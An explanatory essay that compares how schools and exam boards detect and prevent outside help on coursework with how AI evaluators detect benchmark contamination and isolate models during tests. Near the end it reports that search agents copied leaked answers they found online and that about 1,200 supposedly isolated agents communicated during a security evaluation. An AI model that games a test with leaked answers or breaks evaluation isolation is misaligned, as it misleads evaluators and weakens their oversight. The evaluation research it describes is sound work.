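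The best commercial detectors are very accurate on plain AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found near-zero error rates for one of them, Pangram, while open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. The Decoder reports a test of three commercial detectors by the research group Epoch AI. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages from before ChatGPT as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). None of the three missed more than 0.7% of the AI passages that came from simple prompts.

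The admissions study is closer to schoolwork. On essays submitted before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates. But GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers relaxed its confidence threshold and also counted essays it labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. A school that wants to catch partial help may therefore have to accept more false alarms. The researchers could not estimate false negatives because they did not know which recent applicants had used AI, and schools likewise do not know which of their students have used it.

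Detectors do much worse when AI text is less plain. Epoch AI also had models imitate particular authors, and detection rates fell sharply. A student can easily give a chatbot their old essays to imitate, and the result might also fool a teacher who compares the new essay with the old ones. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human. The rate depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting, so a test of a detector can soon go out of date.

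Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on text with several degrees of AI help. They took 642 published abstracts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either rewrite each one or write a new one from the article. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. When Gemini had only reworked the original abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the abstracts' age. After the researchers ran everything through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, both detectors missed over 96% of the AI versions.

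Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their figures support this only if the editing they tested was honest. They asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond the spelling and grammar checks that JCQ allows. Where the rules ban such rewriting, flagging it is correct. Detector scores cannot settle whether the editing was honest, because they do not show whose ideas the text contains.

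Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Many of these flags probably reflect real use of AI, although Karr and colleagues treat the results partly as uneven behaviour by the detector. Pangram flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 74 of which were in theology.

The humanizer result matters more for schools. If every AI user in the earlier 10% example used a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would flag 40 AI essays and 90 honest ones, so 69% of the flagged students would be innocent. A clean result would lower the probability that a student had used AI only slightly, from 10% to 9.7%.

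### Writers of English as a second language

A well-known 2023 study found that AI detectors were biased against non-native writers. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the study tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. One detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays, while the detectors rarely flagged native speakers' writing. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, replied that its detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

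Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a much larger collection of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, together with versions that professional editors had corrected. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%, with four below 1%. The same corrections lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, although the writers and the content were the same.

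This is good evidence that some detectors respond to style, but weaker evidence of bias against non-native writers. The study had no native writers for comparison, and a detector that flags every manuscript is useless whoever the writer is. Park and colleagues did not test the main commercial detectors, and one member of the team works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The four low rates suggest that bias is avoidable. A school would still need figures for its own detector, at the threshold it uses, on writing like that of its students.

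### The cases that exam boards caught

In summer 2025, exam boards penalised students in 5,025 cases of malpractice in GCSEs, AS levels (usually the first year of an A level) and A levels, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Only 100 of the cases involved plagiarism with AI, up from 85 in 2024, while 2,225 involved phones or other communication devices. About 1.38 million students took these qualifications, so there was roughly one AI case for every 14,000 students.

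The figures leave out AI use that nobody noticed, cases still open in November 2025, and cases in which the exam board imposed no penalty. If teachers caught 6% of AI use, as markers did at Reading, 100 cases would mean more than 1,600 in reality. If they caught 1%, there would be 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and the rise from 85 to 100 could come from more cheating or better detection.

FE Week reports that AI accounted for 320 of last year's 420 plagiarism cases in the vocational qualifications that count towards league tables. That is over three times the number for GCSEs and A levels together. The difference may reflect more coursework or stricter reporting, as well as more cheating.

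Severe penalties may also keep the count low. In November 2026 Bauckham warned that undeclared AI help could cost a student a whole GCSE or A level, Tes reported. About a fifth of plagiarism cases in 2025 ended in that kind of penalty, and 36% in a warning. A teacher whose only evidence is an odd style or a detector score may reasonably decide not to refer the student. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools also look at drafts and ask students to explain their work.

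### Searching a model's training data

An evaluator who tests an AI model knows what produced the answers but may not know whether the questions were in its training data. The nearest equivalent of a plagiarism checker is a search of that data. The developer cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, say, a dozen words and looks for each run in the data. If enough of them appear, it counts the question as contaminated. It can then delete the matching documents before training, or compare the finished model's scores on contaminated and clean questions.

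Short runs of text match common phrases, while long ones miss a question if someone has changed a few words. Even an exact match may be harmless. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages but not necessarily the questions. By contrast, *Excess Separability* (2026) cites research in which the search missed paraphrased questions that still inflated scores.

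Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, because most developers do not publish it. They have to trust the developer to search thoroughly and report what it finds. Oren and colleagues note that developers' filters have failed because of bugs or have covered only some benchmarks.

### The question-order test

Oren and colleagues devised a test that does not need the training data. A published benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

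The tester gives the model the questions in their published order and records the log probability, a measure of how well the model predicts the text. The tester then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement many times. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions score higher than the published one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). This is the probability that a model that had not seen the file would score at least this well on the published order. For example, if the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 0.01.

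Getting very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the file into about 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

To check the method, researchers trained a small model on text containing ten planted test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it needed about four copies of a set to detect it reliably.

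Oren and colleagues also ran the test on four public models and eight benchmarks, which gave 31 results. Without contamination, one or two of these would be expected to fall below a p-value of 0.05 by chance, and three did. Two of the three were for MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where the test's usual guarantee did not hold because some of the files were probably not in random order. They rightly called this little evidence of widespread contamination.

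*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the models it covered. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which groups several questions under each passage. If the testers shuffled individual questions, even an uncontaminated model might have predicted the published order more easily, because that order keeps related questions together.

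If the published order of the questions is truly random, the tester can set the false positive rate in advance, which nobody can do for an AI-text detector used on a new group of students. But the test needs log probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. It also works only if the model was trained on the file in its published order, so it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or paraphrased.

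### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised questions more directly. They gave a model the first 60% of a mathematics problem and checked whether its continuation reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. They also checked whether it then gave the right answer, despite having been shown only part of the problem.

In one example, two models received the opening words of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, completed the original question, which asks when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, produced a different question.

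A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed 54.6% of the problems in the benchmark MATH-500 word for word and answered 53.6% of them correctly. Llama completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench newer than both models, neither completed any problems, which makes it unlikely that Qwen is just good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

The control matters even more when the model sees most of the question. Llama exactly completed 10% of the problems from AIME 2025 when given the first 80% of each, even though the competition took place after Llama's release. Short endings are often easy to guess, so an exact match proves little unless the missing part is long and specific.

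The contamination had already misled researchers. Some had found that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues repeated such training with freshly generated arithmetic problems, only rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random and wrong rewards had mostly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

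They did not conclude that Qwen was bad at mathematics. It also did well on some newer problems and outperformed Llama on the fresh arithmetic. The completion test shows that a model saw the questions, but not how much this raised its score. Similarly, a student who saw the exam paper in advance might have passed anyway.

### Paraphrased and translated questions

Completion tests and the question-order test both check for exact memories, but a model can also benefit from much less exact ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that training on altered test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on clean data about the same subject. It also notes that later training with human feedback can erase the probability patterns that many detection methods rely on.

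*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examined an extreme case by training four models on benchmark questions in Arabic and then testing them on the English originals. Scores on MMLU could rise even when two English-only detection methods failed to identify the questions. One method has the model fill in a hidden part of a question, and the other measures the probability the model assigns to the question's least likely words. The researchers propose checking several languages at once. Because they added the questions in a short extra round of training, the experiment shows that translation can hide contamination but not how often it does.

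*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls the use of paraphrased questions evasive contamination. A developer might do this to cheat, but it can also happen by accident when a model learns from another model's output or from online discussions of a benchmark. The paper's detection method removes the model's written reasoning, because a model that still answers a multi-step problem without it may be remembering the answer. A very capable model might solve the problem without writing out the steps, so this sign is more ambiguous than a word-for-word completion. *Excess Separability* proposes examining a model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot do unless the developer releases the model.

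For models, as for students, the finished work is therefore better evidence of assistance than of its absence. A long word-for-word completion of a test question, like a copied passage in an essay, is strong evidence of prior exposure that anyone can check. A model that doesn't reproduce the questions may still have been trained on them in another form. Evaluators have some advantages over teachers. They can repeat a test as often as they like, try it on a model too old to have seen the questions, and accept more false alarms because no student loses a qualification. Without the training data, though, they cannot rule out that a model saw the questions, so many instead compare its scores on public questions with its scores on newly written ones.

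## Supervising the conditions in which work is done

Finished work rarely shows whether whoever produced it had help, so a judge can try to prevent the help instead. England tried this nationally with controlled assessment, the supervised form of coursework that GCSE pupils did from 2009 until the reformed GCSEs replaced it. Evaluators of AI models do something similar when they cut a model off from the internet during a test.

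### Three stages and three levels of control

When QCA decided in 2006 to end most unsupervised coursework, it had not yet worked out what supervision should involve. *Improving GCSE* (Colwill, 2007) proposed separate controls on three stages of a task. Task setting covers who chooses and designs the task. Task taking covers how long pupils have, who supervises them and what help they may use. Task marking covers who gives the marks and who checks them.

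Colwill described a scale of control for each stage. At the top of the scale for setting tasks, the exam board writes the task. Below that, the teacher writes the task and the board approves it, or the teacher follows the board's criteria without needing approval. The scale for marking runs from the exam board marking everything to teachers marking the work with no outside check.

Supervision had the fewest existing rules, and Colwill called it a priority. Under direct supervision, pupils work alone in the same room with limited resources. Under close supervision, the teacher is nearby, but pupils may work in groups and use the internet. Under loose supervision, pupils may work in different places, following rules the teacher has set, as in a survey of a high street. With no supervision, they usually work at home.

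The level of supervision could vary within a single task. In Colwill's example of a history enquiry, pupils spend 8 to 10 hours on loosely supervised research, 2 to 4 hours planning under close supervision, and 2 to 4 hours writing under direct supervision with their notes. Unsupervised work could contribute to the preparation, but pupils would write the final version in front of a teacher.

The regulations that followed used three levels of control: limited, medium and high. Ofqual's *Review of Controlled Assessment in GCSEs* (2013) lists them for the main subjects.

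| Subject | Share of marks | Setting | Taking | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, writing | 60% for all controlled assessment | High | High | Medium |
| English literature | 25% | High | Limited for research and planning, high for analysis | Medium |
| History, geography and sciences | 25% | High | Limited for research and data collection, high for analysis | Medium |
| Foreign languages, writing | 60% including speaking | Limited | High | High |
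| Foreign languages, speaking | 60% including writing | Limited | Medium | Medium |

High control over setting meant the exam board set the task, although teachers could sometimes choose from several or adapt one. Limited control over taking allowed pupils to draw on work they had done with others, as long as each wrote an individual response. Medium control over marking meant the teacher marked the work and the exam board checked a sample.

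### A history task in 2011

Ofqual's subject experts compared history coursework from 2009 with controlled assessment from 2011. In 2009, pupils wrote two pieces of up to 1,250 words each, and the course rules gave no guidance on how long to spend. In 2011, they wrote one piece of up to 2,000 words, still worth 25% of the marks.

The exam board issued four general tasks, one for each option in the course, such as the role of the individual in history, and changed them every year. The teacher adapted the task to whatever the class had studied. Pupils could see it a week before the assessment began, to plan their approach. They then had about four hours in class for research, note-taking, planning and drafting, and another four hours to write up their work under supervision. The rules limited what they could bring to the writing sessions. The teacher marked the result and the exam board moderated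 it.

Colwill's history enquiry would have taken 12 to 18 hours, with at most 4 for the final writing. The 2011 task took 8 hours, half of which went to writing. That left much less time for research, although the chance to do research was one of the main reasons for not using an exam.

The experts still thought the task tested historical writing better than the exam did, because pupils could write at greater length and with more thought. But the task was also supposed to test whether pupils could explain why people have interpreted the past differently, which the exam did not cover. The experts found very little of this, even in work with high marks. They had work from only 17 pupils, two of them at the top two grades, so this is weak evidence about history pupils in general. It also doesn't show whether the time limit, the task or the teaching was the cause.

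### Notes, plans and memorised answers

Controlled assessment often allowed pupils to bring notes but not an essay plan. Ofqual found that teachers could not easily agree on the difference. A page with six headings and a quotation under each might count as notes in one school and as a plan in another. The distinction mattered because someone else could do much of a pupil's thinking by writing a detailed plan before the supervised session.

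Exam boards tried to make the rules more precise, but this raised new questions. One board said teachers could not intervene once a session had begun. A teacher asked on an online forum whether this meant not speaking to pupils in the corridor or dining hall beforehand.

Rules about paper could not stop pupils from memorising a text and reproducing it in the supervised session. In foreign languages, many prepared their written answers in advance and learned them by heart. One teacher told researchers that the task was really "testing their ability to learn French". Ofqual's experts found that weaker pupils sometimes memorised passages they did not necessarily understand.

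If the pupil wrote the memorised text alone, it is some evidence of their French, and the supervised session mostly adds a test of memory. But someone else may have written it. A teacher suspected this in speaking tasks but could not prove it, because the pupils had prepared elsewhere.

The earlier worked example assumed that supervision works. Suppose that half of the 400 incompetent candidates memorise someone else's answer and then pass the supervised test as often as competent candidates do. Of these 200, 160 pass, along with 40 of the other incompetent candidates and 480 competent ones. The probability that a candidate who passes is competent then falls from 0.86 to 480/680, or 0.71, which is the same as for an unsupervised test when half the incompetent candidates had help.

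Writing in foreign languages had high control over both taking and marking, but this was not enough because the levels of control did not cover how long pupils knew the task in advance. The exam board AQA suggested replacing the prepared writing with an unseen task and letting pupils use dictionaries. Similarly, when science teachers received the materials early, pupils could practise an almost identical investigation, and the assessment then mainly tested whether they remembered it.

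### Teachers' confidence in the work

In 2012 Ofqual asked for evidence on controlled assessment, and 486 people answered a question about whether it had improved confidence that work was the pupil's own. According to the 2013 review, 39% said it had, 16% saw no effect, and 21% said it had reduced their confidence. Half of the 39% added a reservation, so the share who were more confident without reservation was about the same as the share who were less confident.

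Supervision could reduce confidence because Ofqual was asking about excessive help from teachers as well as parents, and 14% of respondents said that teachers gave unlimited help while pupils prepared. In answer to a separate question, 27% described controlled assessment as a test of memorising and reproducing prepared work.

Anyone could respond, and Ofqual warned that people with the strongest views may have been the most likely to do so. Of the 510 responses, 458 came from schools and colleges or their teachers. An earlier Ipsos MORI survey of more than 800 teachers was more favourable. It suggested that the controls made teachers more confident about whose work they were marking. On average, 75% of teachers in nine subjects thought controlled assessment was fair, but only 55% of French teachers did. Supervision probably reduced help from parents and websites in most subjects, but it worked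 badly where pupils could learn a whole answer in advance.

### What supervision left out

The controls also removed some of what coursework was meant to test. English teachers wanted pupils to learn to redraft a long piece of writing, but the time limits and restrictions on feedback made this difficult. One teacher regretted not being allowed to answer when a pupil suggested an idea and asked what the teacher thought. An answer could have taught the pupil something, but the help would also have affected the mark.

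In geography fieldwork, a pupil's work was hard to separate from the school's. A class usually had one day in the field and collected data as a group. Teachers supplied questionnaires and led much of the planning, and Ofqual's experts found it difficult to tell which parts pupils had done independently. In science, pupils whose group had collected tidy data had an easier analysis than those whose data were messy. In both subjects, other people had already influenced the work before the supervised part began.

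Colwill warned against calling direct supervision "exam conditions" because the phrase suggested a small exam. By 2013, Ofqual had found that written controlled assessment often took place in surroundings "not unlike the exam hall". In art and design, some schools used the controlled task as practice for the exam. A quarter of respondents thought written exams could test most of the skills controlled assessment was supposed to cover.

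Making a task secure isn't worth losing part of what it was meant to assess if the secured task tests nothing that an exam doesn't. Schools still had to find rooms and computers for these tasks, give up lessons, and supervise pupils who had missed a session. Ofqual concluded that some of the problems were "intractable" and that each subject should have its own arrangements.

### Teachers who needed the grades

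Colwill saw very little evidence for QCA's concern about league tables and performance pay. The GCSE English results of 2012 provided some.

Controlled assessment made up 60% of the marks in the new English courses, compared with 40% for the old coursework. Teachers supervised the tasks and marked most of them, while their schools needed pupils to get at least a grade C. According to Opposs, many schools had already worked out how many more marks each pupil needed.

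Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012) reports that pupils' marks clustered to an unprecedented degree around the totals that schools expected to earn particular grades. Schools had assumed the exam boards would keep January's grade boundaries in June. But examiners thought teachers had marked the June work too generously, and they raised the boundaries. About 10,000 students missed a C they would have got in January, according to SecEd's *Fury as Ofqual blames teachers for GCSE grading fiasco*.

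The average mark for the same piece of work was higher in June than in January. Another five months of teaching could explain that. The clustering is harder to explain that way, but it does not prove that teachers marked dishonestly. A teacher might coach each pupil until the work reached the expected boundary, mark it accurately, and move on to the next. Either way, the marks partly reflected what the school needed. Ofqual thought that the assumed boundaries had affected teaching and supervision as well as marking.

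Among students who had taken the most popular exam in January and submitted controlled assessment in June, 64% received a C. The year before, 65% of English students had. Ofqual calculated that January's boundaries would have raised the 64% to 85%, so the choice of boundaries mattered a great deal. But the similarity to the previous year's figure is poor evidence that the June boundaries were right, because the exam boards deliberately kept national results close to the previous year's.

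Moderation did little to correct the marks. Exam boards accepted a teacher's marks if they were within 6% of the moderator's, which was enough to move many pupils across a grade boundary. Moderators also checked one part of the course at a time, so they could not see a pattern that appeared only in pupils' total marks. Speaking tasks were not recorded, so moderators could not check those marks, and in 2013 Ofqual proposed to stop counting them towards the English grade.

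SecEd says headteachers were furious about the report and felt that Ofqual was blaming them. Ofqual's chief executive replied that the system was at fault. None of the schools that Ofqual's researchers interviewed thought it had done anything improper, but many suspected that other schools nearby had.

Ofqual judged that the move to controlled assessment had dealt with outside help and plagiarism but not adequately with help from teachers. A supervisor with a reason to want high marks can still help a pupil even when no one else can.

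### Who sets, runs and grades an AI test

AI tests have the same three stages: choosing the questions, deciding what the model may use while it answers, and grading the result. The model's developer often does all three.

| Stage | GCSE history in 2011 | AI test with little control | AI test with strict control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The exam board sets a general task and the teacher adapts it | The developer chooses published questions | An outside body writes questions and keeps them private |
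| Taking | Pupils do research under limited control, then write under supervision | The model can search the live web | The model has a fixed set of tools and no outside connection |
| Marking | The teacher marks and the exam board checks a sample | The developer grades its own model | An independent evaluator grades the model |

AI evaluators can standardise working conditions in a way that Ofqual could not. Schools interpreted the same rules differently, but evaluators can copy a computer environment and give every model the same files, tools and time limit, so they don't have to decide whether a conversation in the corridor counts as assistance.

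A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest at least as serious as the one in schools, because it supervises the candidate and benefits from a high score, as English departments did in 2012. Automatic grading leaves less room for generous marking, but the developer may still choose which tools to allow, how many attempts to make and which result to publish. There is usually no equivalent of an exam board to check a sample.

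Strict control at one stage does not make up for weak control at another. If the model copies its final answer from a website, an independent grader who sees only that answer will still give it full marks.

### Answers that agents find during a test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened with three research agents from Perplexity. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The owner of a dataset there can restrict access to it, but anyone with access can upload an unrestricted copy.

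The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The figure was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, a science test. Like the agent that used a homework-help site, they sometimes replaced their own answer with the one they found.

Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the questions for which the agents had found copies. Accuracy on these fell by about 15%. Because the questions were the same, differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. On GPQA, the agents had done no better on leaked questions than on the rest, but blocking the site did lower the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research.

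If the 15% means percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. A difference this small would rarely change a user's opinion of a model, but it could change a close ranking.

The effect was larger in some older tests. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in Han and colleagues' earlier trials, but medical questions appear on many revision sites and forums, so blocking one site would not have helped much.

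Evaluators can also try to block pages by date. This is common when they test forecasting on events that have already happened, because the model should see only what people knew beforehand. *Temporal Leakage* (2026) checked the date filters of two search engines.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* reports that Google's date filter let through at least one page with important information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did for 81%. The pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

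The leaks made a mediocre forecaster look good. With the leaked pages, the model had a Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts, so lower is better) of 0.10. With clean pages it scored 0.24. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so the model had shown almost no forecasting ability.

### Sealing off the test environment

Complete isolation is more reliable than a list of blocked sites, and Wang and colleagues recommend it. But cutting the connection does not remove answers that are already inside the environment. If a model has to repair software in a programming test, for instance, the files it receives must not include a later version that already contains the repair. Evaluators must also check what they put into the environment, not only what can reach it from outside.

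Evaluators also have to check that the isolation works. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a security evaluation, much as exam candidates in separate rooms might compare answers. Once agents share what they have learned, evaluators can no longer treat each result as independent evidence of what one agent can do alone.

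OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training. In October it said that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access while they trained. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models use a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes training without live internet access as part of the company's safety measures.

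These measures are meant to prevent harm, not to make test scores fairer. A stored copy of the web can still contain benchmark questions, and a model that trains with it may learn the answers. But evaluators can search a stored copy for leaks, remove them and give every model the same pages. The researchers who tested the date filters recommend dated copies of this kind.

### What isolation leaves unmeasured

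An evaluator who turns off web search to prevent cheating cannot measure how well a model does research. Wang and colleagues tested one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with and without search. On MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test, search raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6%. Their checks found leaked answers for only 23 of the 2,450 questions. Even if the agent got all 23 right only because of the leak, that would explain about 1 of the 12 percentage points gained, so most of the improvement probably came from useful research.

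The MedMCQA results call for the opposite caution. Search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, but nearly a quarter of the answers had leaked, which could account for much of the 15-point gain. Since the two tests used the same agent and tools, evaluators cannot decide in general how much to trust search results and have to check each test for leaks.

A stored web lets an agent search, compare sources and follow links, but it goes out of date, and evaluators cannot use it to test whether the agent can find today's news or use a website that changes as people interact with it. Evaluators who want to test those abilities need the live web and must accept some risk of leaks.

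Evaluators can give a model the same test under several sets of conditions if it keeps no memory between attempts. Schools can't do this with pupils, because a pupil who has written an essay under supervision cannot write it again at home as if for the first time. Han and colleagues tested models with no search, with Hugging Face blocked, and with only older pages allowed. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face lowered that score only modestly. Publishing all of these scores gives readers more information than publishing the score from one set of conditions.

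### Help that the model brings with it

None of these conditions removes what a model learned in training. Like the pupil who has learned a French essay by heart, a model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them when someone watches it work or cuts off its connection.

Search agents can draw on memory even when they seem to be doing research. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a newer version limited to facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the new questions correctly. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human testers took about as long on both tests and solved a similar number of questions, so the new questions do not seem to be harder.

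The agents apparently already knew many of the older answers and used search to confirm them. This broke no rule, and someone who only wants a correct answer may not mind. But their BrowseComp scores made them look better at searching than they were. Supervising every search would not have changed those scores, because the advantage came from the choice of questions.

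## Setting fresh tasks and keeping them secret

Supervision does not stop candidates from using answers they learned beforehand, but a new question can make those answers useless. This is why exam boards write new papers every year and keep them secret until the exam starts. A new task gives less protection when candidates work on it for months, because they can get help with it between sessions. This problem arose in GCSE computer science in 2017.

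### The computer science project

The course was new, and its first students were due to finish in summer 2018. Exams carried 80% of the marks and a programming project the other 20%. Ofqual had allowed the project so students could show their skills in a more realistic setting, but it knew they might cheat, and later called its decision "finely balanced".

The exam boards released the tasks on 1 September 2017. Students had until 31 March to spend up to 20 supervised hours writing a program and evaluating it. Neither they nor their teachers were allowed to discuss the task outside these sessions. Teachers marked the projects. The boards visited some schools, checked more of the marking than in other subjects, and compared project marks with exam marks to find schools whose marking looked wrong.

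The tasks soon appeared online anyway. Ofqual's *Consultation on revised assessment arrangements for GCSE computer science* (2017) describes a forum post asking for help with one of them. The post received a full solution within half an hour and had over 2,500 views by November. Another task was briefly on sale, and someone on a forum used mainly by teachers pointed out that there were "literally hundreds" of solutions online.

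Ofqual already had reason to worry, because that summer one exam board had suspected malpractice at about 10% of the schools that took its older computing GCSE. Almost two-thirds of the cases resolved by November were confirmed as malpractice.

### Why supervision was not enough

The programming tasks had to stay secret for seven months while students across the country worked on them and went home between sessions, whereas a written exam has to stay secret only until it starts. Teachers could stop students from bringing in a printed solution, but not from using one they remembered. In Ofqual's *Analysis of responses to our consultation on revised assessment arrangements* (2018), a teacher with several students whose parents were programmers worried about them "reading Dad's solution on the bus on the way to school". Another teacher had seen students go home stuck and come back confident.

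One teacher saw nothing wrong with this, because students still had to understand the code and reproduce it from memory. The teacher was partly right. A program is probably harder to reproduce without understanding than a French paragraph, since a small slip can stop it from working. But students were also supposed to design the program, and those who had read a solution no longer had to.

The secrecy rules also stopped honest teachers from comparing notes with colleagues at other schools, though doing so might have helped them recognise copied work. Some of the people asking for advice online seemed to be teachers who wanted to prepare their classes, and they were breaking the rules too.

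### Why Ofqual could not correct individual marks

Nobody could tell which students had cheated, so Ofqual could not simply leave the project in place and tell the exam boards to penalise them. The 2,500 views might have come from students, teachers or programmers who had never heard of the GCSE. The boards could not see private discussions, and they could normally insist on the removal of a post only if it contained copyrighted material, such as the task itself. Even a program identical to one online was not proof of cheating, because a student could have reached the same solution independently. Ofqual (2018) also asked whether a student who came across a solution by accident should receive the same penalty as one who went looking for it.

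Two exam boards, AQA and WJEC, wanted to count the project in 2018 and see how well the new checks worked. Some respondents argued that a component worth 20% could not do much harm. If a leaked solution raised a student's project mark from 50% to 90%, the student's total would rise by 8 marks out of 100. That would hardly change the national ranking, but Ofqual objected that it could still lift a student near a boundary into a higher grade. Many investigations might also delay everyone's results, because the boards need enough confirmed marks to set the boundaries.

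Ofqual received 2,556 responses to its consultation, about half of them from individual teachers. Of those who answered the question, 70% agreed that the project had shortcomings. Ofqual's *Revised arrangements for GCSE computer science* (2018) also reports that 75% thought changes should be made. This slightly overstates support, because the question was only for people who had agreed there were shortcomings. The 75% were 1,326 people, just over half of all respondents.

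On 8 January 2018 Ofqual announced that the project would not count towards grades in 2018 or 2019. Schools still had to set aside 20 hours for it. This removed any advantage from the leak, but honest students also lost credit for their work, which some had already finished.

The grade also measured less programming than before. The 2018 exam papers already existed, so Ofqual had to change the weightings to fit them. The share of marks for analysing problems and designing programs fell from 30% to between 15% and 20%. The exams still tested some of the same skills. Computing at School, a teachers' association, found that 24% to 42% of the exam marks, depending on the board, were for things students should have learned from the project.

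### The move to an exam

Ofqual kept the temporary arrangement until 2021 while it looked for a permanent one. *Future assessment arrangements for GCSE computer science* (2018) considers ten options. If teachers set their own tasks, students might find fewer solutions online, but teachers would have more work and the risk of cheating would remain. A supervised task of about five hours would fit into one day. But schools with many candidates might not have enough computers for everyone to take it at once, and students who took it first could tell the others what the task was.

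Ofqual decided on an exam, which it defined as an assessment set and marked by the exam board and taken by all students at the same time under supervision. According to *Decisions on future assessment arrangements for GCSE (9 to 1) computer science*, students would have to design, write, test and refine programs in the exam from 2022, and these skills would again earn 30% of the marks. The boards could offer the exam on paper or on screen.

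Ofqual now wants to remove that choice. Its November 2026 proposals for a new computing GCSE include a compulsory on-screen test of practical skills, within a total exam time of three and a half hours. Students who write code on paper cannot run it to find their mistakes, so an on-screen test could bring back part of what the project assessed, though not the experience of working on one program for 20 hours. Schools would also need enough working computers for all their candidates at once, and in 2018 Ofqual doubted that every school had them.

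### Matching new questions to an old test

A benchmark that has been public for years has much the same problem as the leaked GCSE tasks. The answers are online, and outsiders cannot tell which models have learned them. But an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and check whether a model scores lower on them. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

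Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from AI. Each writer saw three of the original problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After further checks, the team selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. In all, it discarded over 40% of the 2,108 problems it started with.

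People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. They solved only about 60 problems from each test, too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty. The strongest models scored about the same on both tests, which is more reassuring because harder questions would probably have lowered their scores too.

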